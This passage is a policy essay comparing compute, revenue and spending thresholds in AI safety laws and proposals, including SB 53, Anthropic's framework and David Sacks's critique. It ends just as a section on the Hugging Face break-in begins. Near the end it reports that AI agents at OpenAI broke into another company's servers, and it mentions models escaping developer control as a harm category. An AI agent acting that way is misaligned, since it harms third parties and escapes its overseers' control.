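Neither work would use the compute figure alone to decide what a developer must do to make a model safe. Heim and Koessler want the cutoff to trigger notice to the regulator, tests of the model and an assessment of its risks. The results would then determine which safeguards the law requires. A developer might have to secure its model as soon as the model crosses the cutoff, but could relax those precautions if the tests found nothing dangerous. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they begin a full ecological study.

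As a rule of thumb, a crude measure such as training compute should trigger duties that cost little and can be reversed. California's requirement that every developer above 10^26 operations publish a short transparency report fits this rule well. Illinois's yearly audit fits less well, although it applies only to large frontier developers.

Filtering models by compute also affects competition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a compute cutoff, and questioned whether regulation should depend on compute at all. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied in autumn 2024 that the alternative would entrench the largest companies. If regulators judged models only by their dangerous capabilities, every new model would need testing. If a full set of tests cost $500,000, testing would add less than 1% to the computing bill for a $70 million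 training run and about 7% for a $7 million run, and it would cost ten times as much as a $50,000 run.

This is a good argument for having some filter, but a revenue cutoff would spare small companies too. Transformer argues that measures such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact track capability less closely than compute does, and that many of them are known only after release. Last year's revenue is known before release, but it doesn't indicate what a new model can do.

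### Ball's objection about cost

The policy writer Dean Ball made a different argument against compute cutoffs in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). A bank that faces stricter rules above a certain size has a reason to accept them, because companies generally want to grow. Compute, however, is a cost that companies already try to reduce, and a cutoff gives them another reason to use less of it. Ball's examples included a Cohere model that, by his account, came out a year after the original GPT-4 and outperformed it with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

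At the prices above, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $84 million. A method that produced the same model with 0.99 × 10^26 operations would save nearly $15 million in computing. If crossing the cutoff also cost $10 million, the law would raise the reward for finding that method by about two-thirds. It would add nothing to the reward for the same improvement in a run of 10^27 operations, because that run would stay far above the cutoff.

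A developer with a better method can also get a better model from a run of the same size. Leading developers have mostly done this. The Institute for Law and AI cites research that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months, yet the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Ball concedes that frontier developers want massive scale. His objection applies more strongly to companies just above the cutoff that compete on price.

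Heim and Koessler describe gains in efficiency as "natural progress rather than active circumvention", since a developer can't simply decide to have a better method. This is a fair answer to the charge that companies will dodge the rule at will. But it doesn't help a regulator identify dangerous models, because a capable model below the threshold escapes scrutiny whatever its developer intended.

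Ball also thought that lawmakers would face a bad choice as methods improved. If they raised the cutoff to keep up with the largest runs, the rule would cover only a few big companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they held it at 10^26, it would eventually cover much of the industry. He proposed dropping compute as a trigger for regulating models, but he was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest runs. His position on reporting is therefore close to Heim and Koessler's, but he disagrees with them about whether a developer that crosses the cutoff should also have to test its model.

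### Computing that the total leaves out

A model also uses computing power each time it answers a question, which engineers call inference. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they have more computing power to use. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can therefore differ in what they can do in practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing compute cutoffs and found that they all attach duties to training but not to inference. It still considers the cutoffs useful for picking out models for attention at the training stage.

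Total training compute has also become harder to interpret. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024, later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and rarely more than 14%, so leaving it out made little difference. Developers have since begun relying on reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written in 2025 with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

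A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much this can matter. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on GPT-4o and spent less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute on the extra training, although OpenAI has not published either detail. Epoch AI judges that using that much compute for further pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of o1's gain, however, came from letting it compute for longer before it answered.

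A small model can learn by imitating a larger one, and the small model's total may leave out the computing used to train the larger model. A company can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to software tools, which requires no further training.

### How far the replies go

Defenders have proposed changing the number, combining compute with other measures, and counting more kinds of computing.

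Lawmakers can lower a compute cutoff when methods improve across the industry. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimate that shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have had to lower a cutoff of 10^26 operations to about 1.3 × 10^25. The lower cutoff would also cover developers with much smaller budgets, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that wanting to spare them is a reason to raise the cutoff instead.

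No adjustment to the cutoff can account for differences between models trained at the same time. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for the developer and the release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. A cutoff that suits one will be badly wrong for the other. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates would be enough if pre-training were merely becoming more efficient, but that they probably can't keep up when developers change the whole training process.

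Adding a second test to a compute threshold can narrow or widen a rule's coverage, depending on whether a model must meet both tests or only one. The American state laws require both for their heavier duties, so the revenue test exempts more developers. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, so the added measure covers more models. Only the European approach addresses the complaint that capable models fall below the compute threshold. Tests that developers run after crossing the threshold can clear harmless models, but they can't find dangerous ones below it. Finding those means checking smaller models too, which brings back part of the expense that the threshold was meant to save.

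The law in the EU and in the three American states already counts compute used in training after pre-training, and the explanatory text of the EU Act also includes compute used to generate synthetic data. This deals with the simplest omission from the compute total, but every operation still counts equally, even though one spent on reasoning training may add far more capability than one spent on pre-training.

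Inference compute is harder to include. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This might track capability better, but it would lose much of the appeal of training compute alone, because the amount of inference depends partly on customers and nobody knows it before training. The Institute for Law and AI considered including inference compute and thought it might be impractical because developers rarely publish the figures.

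### How tightly compute still tracks capability

Both sides' conclusions depend on how strongly training compute affects a model's capability, and the best evidence for those who defend compute cutoffs comes from Mertens and colleagues. They collected scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Ten times as much compute would lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Some of the compute figures are outside estimates, but compute remained the main driver of performance when the researchers excluded them.

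Training compute was a much weaker guide to the scores of models that did not set new records. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. A compute cutoff could therefore have covered the models that set new records while missing smaller ones that later matched them.

The benefits of better methods may depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes, a new model design and a better balance between model size and data, account for most of the gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves a tenth of the compute in a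 small run and three-quarters in one 100,000 times as large. A small developer that copied such a technique would gain little, which supports the case for compute cutoffs.

Reasoning models weaken that case. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because they had no data on inference, and when these were added back, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that developers turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning. Even loss, the first link between compute and capability, no longer captures all of training. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers use a form of loss to compare their models. In *Measuring model capabilities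 for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss after pre-training doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the 809-model study for today's leading models. One of the few disclosures supports the critics. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

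## The case for cutoffs based on the company

A compute cutoff can miss a capable model from a leading developer if the developer trained it efficiently. A cutoff based on the company would close this gap. The law would apply to developers with large revenue or research spending, and could cover all of their models regardless of training compute. Supporters disagree about which measure to use, and only a spending cutoff would cover a laboratory that spends billions on research but sells nothing.

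### Revenue and the cost to start-ups

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers cutoffs based on revenue. Its funds invest in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in exempting them. It has also backed Leading the Future, a political group that works against AI regulation, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Writing for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that cutoffs based on compute or training cost will catch the companies that lawmakers want to spare.

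To compete, a small team may have to spend as much on a model as a large company does. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90% of a model's cost comes before the final training run, in experiments, data preparation and failed attempts. On that estimate, a start-up whose final run costs $10 million may have spent $100 million in total, the cost cutoff in some proposals. It can also be unclear whose costs to count. If one company spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, the second company's cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million.

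A revenue cutoff avoids this puzzle because a company earns revenue only after selling something, and by then it can better afford lawyers and auditors. Appenzeller and Perault point to cutoffs of $550 billion in a federal bill on online platforms and $100 billion in a Texas proposal. They reject a Colorado proposal of $5 million as too low, but they don't settle on a figure of their own. California's $500 million cutoff is 100 times the Colorado figure and 0.5% of the Texas one.

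The case for cutoffs based on the company is mostly about which companies can afford to comply. Supporters also say that a revenue test reflects how people use a system rather than how a company built it, but revenue measures only what customers pay, so a free model can have a hundred million users and earn nothing.

### Spending and the company's conduct

Dean Ball, who objected to compute cutoffs in 2024, later developed an alternative with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they argue that much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. Two models can also be more dangerous together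 than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can supply unpublished facts about biological weapons. A rule based on one model's training compute will miss all of these risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so American regulators supervise the bank as a whole. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. AI models are more like financial products, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways around their safeguards.

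Regulating the company also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. SB 53 requires a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, so someone has to decide when a modification is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities found in the models it is training, storing or running. It would also disclose major decisions made between reports.

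Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. They expect such a rule to need fewer updates than a compute cutoff, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. In 2025, they counted five to ten such companies in the United States. As an intermediate step, they would also accept a rule that covers a whole company once it has trained one model above a compute cutoff.

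Ball and Ramakrishnan treat heavy spending as a sign that a company is at the frontier and needs watching, while Appenzeller and Perault treat it as something a start-up must do to survive.

### How SB 53 arrived at $500 million

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. On 7 July, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested exempting smaller developers with a cutoff of either about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Nine days later, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to an amendment that added the revenue cutoff but not the spending one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for that day's hearing, explains that the change would avoid "undue burdens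 on smaller startups" and credits the revenue figure to Anthropic.

In early September, legislators raised the figure to $500 million. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure therefore came from political bargaining, and the stated reason for it was unrelated to how dangerous a company of that size might be. The same amendments created the lower tier of duties for frontier developers with less revenue. Transformer reported that the new figure exempted all but the largest developers, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The governor approved the bill on 29 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB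 53* (2025).

The revenue test counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates, from any business. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. The law imposes no requirements on these companies unless they train a model above the compute cutoff. If one of them did, its revenue from mortgages or groceries would count the same as revenue from AI.

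Total revenue is at least easy to find in a company's accounts. To measure AI revenue alone, someone would have to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's advertising income came from the AI summaries above its results. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless proposed such a test in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal revived the spending alternative that California had left out. Anthropic has an interest here too, since the rules would apply to it and its competitors.

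### Three hard cases

Suppose three developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

- A laboratory spends $2 billion a year on AI research and has no revenue.
- A retailer with $20 billion in revenue spent $200 million on a single model for use in its own stores.
- A foreign developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It spends $200 million a year and earns $10 million.

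Whether they owe the full set of duties depends on the test:

| Test | Laboratory with no revenue | Retailer | Foreign open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone (SB 53 in early July 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 as enacted, upper tier | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
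| Federal FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

Many AI laboratories now have a lot of money and no revenue. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts $94.3 billion invested since 2024 in 119 new research laboratories, most of which still have no revenue, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). That is an average of almost $800 million each, although some work on robotics or scientific research rather than general-purpose models. One of the best known, Safe Superintelligence, has no product. In July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in it, and the laboratory said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

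If a laboratory like this passed 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require very little of it. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to outsiders, so a laboratory that kept its model to itself would not have to publish one. It also would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from using the model internally, because only large frontier developers must do so. It would still have other basic duties, such as reporting incidents. But the Assembly committee argued for the internal-use summaries on the grounds that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment", and that argument applies especially to a laboratory that has not released anything.

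Appenzeller and Perault would defend the exemption. They argue that investors give small developers large sums because training is expensive, and that treating these developers as "Big Tech" for spending the money would put them further behind. Their argument is more convincing for a start-up that spends $100 million than for one that spends $2 billion, since a fixed compliance cost is a far smaller share of the larger budget.

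A spending cutoff would cover the richest of these laboratories but miss many others. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that the company, founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion to train AI with less data and compute. Spread evenly over three years, that would be about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample figure. If its research succeeded, the company might also build a very capable model without reaching a compute cutoff.

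The retailer comes under SB 53's upper tier as soon as its model passes 10^26 operations, just as Google would. It could avoid this by licensing another company's model and customizing it, though the law's wording leaves some room to argue that it must then count the original developer's compute as well. *More on SB 53* expects most companies outside the AI industry to customize licensed models anyway, because building a frontier model is so expensive. Appenzeller and Perault's argument suggests that a company with $20 billion in revenue can afford the paperwork. A spending cutoff of $1 billion would exempt the retailer, which makes sense if the main danger comes from continuous work at the frontier. But a retailer may well be worse than a specialist lab at protecting a powerful model from theft.

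None of the money tests in the table covers the foreign open-weight developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, warned against general company-size cutoffs partly for this reason. It cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. Three business groups quoted the warning when they asked legislators to amend SB 53. But DeepSeek's models at the time were probably trained with well under 10^26 operations, so California's compute cutoff would have missed them too. Alibaba, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, would exceed the revenue cutoff on its online shopping business alone.

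Some supporters of SB 53 saw the exemption as an advantage. *SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue cutoff was still $100 million, says the bill avoids unreasonable burdens on open-source developers by covering only the largest and wealthiest companies. The gap troubles Ball and Ramakrishnan more. They accept that dangerous abilities may spread to many developers behind the frontier, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They think a separate rule might work if there were only a few such developers. If there were many, they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

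### How companies can shift the money

Under accounting rules, companies generally record revenue when they deliver a service, so a company may not be able to push revenue into the next year just by sending its invoices late. It could, however, delay the start of a contract from November to January. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule limits this kind of delay by counting planned spending as well as past spending, but the regulator would then depend partly on the company's forecasts.

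Selling through a partner can also reduce a developer's reported revenue. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $600 million for access to a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps 20%. The developer may report $600 million, which is above California's cutoff, or $480 million, which is below it, depending on which company counts as the seller under accounting rules.

A large company could also pay another firm to do the regulated work. *More on SB 53* warns that size cutoffs favor large buyers that hire smaller, exempt firms. A bank might pay an independent laboratory $300 million to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and then license it. The bank would not count as the developer, and the laboratory would stay below $500 million in revenue if it had no other large customers, so neither would owe the full set of duties.

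Research spending depends even more on definitions. Appenzeller and Perault discuss a model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning one of Meta's. They put the cost of the final training run at under $1,000, but say the total would be closer to $1 billion if it included all of the two companies' related research and development. The total also depends on when purchases are counted. A laboratory that buys $1.5 billion of chips and uses them for five years could report $1.5 billion in the first year or $300 million a year for five years. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts what a developer has "spent" on research and doesn't specify which method to use.

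They do answer the objection that companies could split their spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to split would be obvious. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address a single company that records some of its research as product development. Such reclassifying matters most near the cutoff. A company that spends $1.1 billion could avoid a $1 billion cutoff by reclassifying a tenth of its spending, while one that spends $10 billion would have to reclassify nine-tenths.

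### Whether danger follows the company or the model

The main disagreement is about where the danger comes from, and better accounting rules would not settle it. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety depends on how a company tests, guards and uses its models. *More on SB 53*, which considers the risks small, responds to the revenue exemption by arguing that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it.

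Danger will tend to grow with a company's resources if the worst harms come from stolen training methods, sabotage or AI systems that the company runs internally on a huge scale. But a developer's revenue and research budget are irrelevant if the worst harms come from a model that can help anyone with a copy build a weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. This definition would include a small developer's model as soon as it performed that well.

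How long spending remains a useful guide to danger therefore depends on how soon others can copy the leaders cheaply. If the cost of developing dangerous abilities falls as quickly as the cost of reaching the modest test scores that Mertens and colleagues studied, a $1 billion spending cutoff will cover the first companies to develop them but miss many that follow a few years later.

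## The argument that low cutoffs protect the largest developers

Anthropic's proposal to combine a compute cutoff with a revenue or spending cutoff started a public dispute in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote the next day that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought it would burden the leading developers' smaller rivals. AI safety advocates called the same bill too weak and thought it would shield the leading developers from the government.

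### Who the draft bill would cover

Much of Sacks's argument depends on whether 10^25 operations alone would bring a developer under the bill. Under the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June 2026, they would not, because a developer must also pass $500 million in yearly AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion in research spending. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the framework the same way. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), a critical Chinese analysis, counts only five companies that meet both the compute and financial tests today: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

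24/7 Wall St. mentions only the compute figure when it describes the bill, but Anthropic's own statements suggest that both tests apply. A spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called it a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

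It is still unclear whether all of the bill's duties would apply only to large companies. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a passage of the bill that refers to a "frontier developer". In California's law, that term includes every developer above the compute cutoff, whatever its revenue. The framework calls a company that meets both tests a "covered developer". If the bill follows California's law, it could place a few duties on every developer above 10^25 and the rest only on large companies.

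The answer matters most to small companies. The table compares three imaginary developers, again assuming that compliance costs $10 million a year:

| Developer | Cost as a share of revenue | 10^25 alone | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act's entry line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and a largest run of 2 × 10^25 | 50% | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Challenger with $600 million in AI revenue and a largest run of 3 × 10^25 | 1.7% | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
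| Leading laboratory with $50 billion in AI revenue and a largest run of 10^27 | 0.02% | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Sacks's case

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarizes his argument. The leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, roughly a hundred times the proposed cutoff, so rules written for the most advanced systems would also apply to much less capable ones. Smaller firms and independent developers would struggle to absorb the cost, while rich laboratories could manage it. Sacks had argued before that small, focused models put pressure on the big providers because they are cheaper and faster. A rule that made those models more expensive would protect the leaders from some of their toughest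 price competition.

The claim that the bill will "eventually" cover most of Silicon Valley also depends on the falling price of computing. If the price keeps halving every two years, the training run of 10^25 operations that Heim and Koessler priced at about $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $1 million by 2030, which a small start-up could afford.

This argument is strong against a 10^25 cutoff used alone, but much weaker if the bill also has a revenue or spending test. As computing gets cheaper, almost every serious developer will pass 10^25, and coverage will depend on that second test. Few people would call a company with more than $500 million in AI revenue a start-up, even if such companies become common in Silicon Valley.

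Sacks's argument is still somewhat persuasive for companies like the challenger in the table, which Anthropic's framework would cover but the FRONTIER Act would not. The framework, like California's law, leaves some doubt about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original training. If it must, a software company with $600 million in AI revenue could become a covered developer by cheaply modifying an open-weight model.

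Regular updates could fix some of this. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, and suggests that a capability test may eventually make sense. The draft bill appears less flexible. Hashim reports that it does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. If the cutoffs were just as hard to change, Sacks would have good reason to worry about how low 10^25 will seem in ten years.

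### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish replied that the lower line would probably burden Anthropic more than its peers, though he admitted he could not see their figures. He based this on his disclosure that most of the year's Claude models fell below 10^26. If Anthropic had ten models, eight of them between 10^25 and 10^26, and a rival had ten models above 10^26, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 would newly cover eight of Anthropic's models and none of the rival's.

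The comparison could easily come out differently. Large developers often sell small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and a rival with twenty models between the two cutoffs would face a greater burden than Anthropic. Only some of the costs depend on the number of models. Under the framework, a developer would publish a system card (a report on a model's tests and abilities) for a new model that is materially more capable, or less well guarded, than its earlier ones. But it would write one safety framework and publish a risk report every six months regardless of how many models it had. Anthropic already publishes extensive reports of this kind, so covering more of its models might add little to its costs.

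McCandlish's reply also compares Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, while Sacks was comparing all of them with much smaller companies. Both could be right, because a lower cutoff might cost Anthropic $5 million more than it costs OpenAI and still do far more damage to a company with $20 million in revenue. The revenue and spending test is a better answer to Sacks, if the bill contains it.

### What the theory of capture predicts

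Economists have long suspected that large companies shape regulation for their own benefit. George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* treats regulation as something that an industry tries to acquire, because the state can do things that no company can do for itself: keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products, fix prices and hand out subsidies. In return, the industry provides votes and money.

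Stigler argued that this works because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are spread out. If a rule gives ten companies $100 million each and costs 100 million customers $10 each, every company has a reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any customer loses enough to make reading the bill worthwhile. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. He also examined state limits on truck weights in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railroads carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

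Anthropic's framework doesn't include the strongest of these favors, a license requirement for starting an AI company or training a model, so any effect on newcomers would have to come from compliance costs. Huxiu makes the most careful version of this argument, since it accepts that the bill would cover only five companies now. Those five already have safety teams, outside evaluators and reporting systems. A company that crosses the threshold later would have to put all of these in place, which Huxiu compares to buying an extremely expensive ticket.

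The same theory can explain why small companies win exemptions. Stigler observed that small firms often get more from regulation than their market share would suggest, because politicians also consider these firms' votes and influence. Governments that set production or import quotas, for instance, usually gave small firms generous ones. California's late increase in its revenue cutoff fits this pattern at least as well as it fits the idea that regulation protects the leaders. Capture theory predicts that somebody in the industry will benefit, but not who, or whether the benefit will come from strict rules or weak ones.

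### Motive, advantage and merit

Critics of Anthropic often argue that the company wants a rule for its own advantage, infer that the rule would give it one, and conclude that the rule is bad. Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others, and each needs different evidence.

Evidence about motive comes from what a company says in private, what it lobbies for, and what it does when safety and profit conflict. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, published a list of nine actions that he thought undermined Anthropic's claim to put safety first. They included circulating the draft bill and dropping the company's commitment to pause if it could not show that its models were safe. Amodei answered with a list of actions that had cost the company money, such as aggressively filtering out biological risks and refusing to sell to companies based in China.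 According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. Lists like these are unlikely to settle what Anthropic's motives are.

Huxiu points out that the leak came shortly before Anthropic was due to present itself to investors ahead of its stock market listing, and that a predictable federal law would reduce the political risk in its share price. But Politico published the draft, so the date is weak evidence of Anthropic's intentions. The company's changing proposals are better evidence, though mixed. Between 2025 and 2026 it raised its suggested revenue cutoff fivefold and began to count only revenue from AI, which exempts more companies. Over the same period it went from supporting a California law with a compute cutoff of 10^26 operations to proposing 10^25, which covers more models.

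Anthropic's position in Massachusetts is harder to explain as an attempt to burden start-ups. A state senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic supports it, although the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors. Anthropic could still gain if it were better prepared than they are, so the example is evidence against a motive of burdening start-ups but does not rule out other selfish motives.

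Researchers can test whether a rule gives large companies an advantage by comparing what compliance costs firms of different sizes, and by estimating whether fewer companies enter the market or grow than would have without the rule. They don't need to know why large companies supported it. Large companies may still have an advantage even if start-ups are exempt. Huxiu argues that government buyers could require the bill's evaluations and risk reports in their tenders. An exempt start-up might then have to produce them anyway or lose the contract.

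A rule that entrenches large companies can still be worth having. If it prevented $1 billion of expected harm a year, cost developers $50 million and raised prices by a total of $200 million, the public would be far better off, though lawmakers should look for a version with less effect on competition. A rule that favors no company can also cost more than it is worth. To show that a rule is bad, critics have to compare the harm it prevents with all its costs, and Sacks's argument is mainly about the costs.

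### What large developers gain from weak rules

The safety advocates who attacked the draft thought it would help Anthropic in a different way, by making dangerous models hard to block. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Huxiu says that no publicly known AI accident has met this standard. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer. He also says that evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit.

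Limits like these could be worth far more to a leading developer than any advantage it gains from burdens on start-ups. If a model earned $1 billion a month, a three-week suspension would cost about $700 million in sales. Even if only a fifth of that were profit, the $140 million lost would pay for 14 years of compliance at $10 million a year. Anthropic has reason to take the risk of suspension seriously. Mowshowitz notes that the government blocked its Claude Fable 5 model earlier in the year, by a process he calls "terrible" and "ad hoc".

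Other large developers have also pushed for lighter or more uniform rules. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts proposal, warned of "fragmented oversight" and suggested a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI's plan for federal legislation describes preemption, the overriding of state laws, in far more detail than its thresholds or how to measure them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that match industry practice have become law. Such laws change little for the leading developers, which already do most of what the laws require.

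This evidence has limits too. A company that hoped to raise its rivals' costs would also oppose the Massachusetts proposal, because the proposal covers only large developers. Anthropic's bill is also stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, and Hashim considers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research good. Cimino defended the high bar for blocking a model as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, and said the harm thresholds came from California law. He also promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep an important role, such as setting standards for evaluators.

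Still, if the bill contains the framework's revenue and spending test, the safety advocates' explanation of how it would help large developers is more convincing than Sacks's. The five companies the test would cover today would gain protection from sudden federal orders and stricter state laws. The smallest start-ups would face no new costs, but they would gain little from preemption of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which already exempt them from the most expensive duties.

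## The argument that high cutoffs miss dangerous systems

Some critics think the cutoff of 10^26 operations already in American law covers too few models, whereas Sacks complained that a cutoff of 10^25 would cover too many developers. The critics of the higher cutoff cite two events from 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and California's new safety law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models that year, including some of the most capable, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure is good evidence that the cutoff is too high, but the break-in mainly exposed a separate gap in what the law requires developers to report.

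### The break-in at Hugging Face

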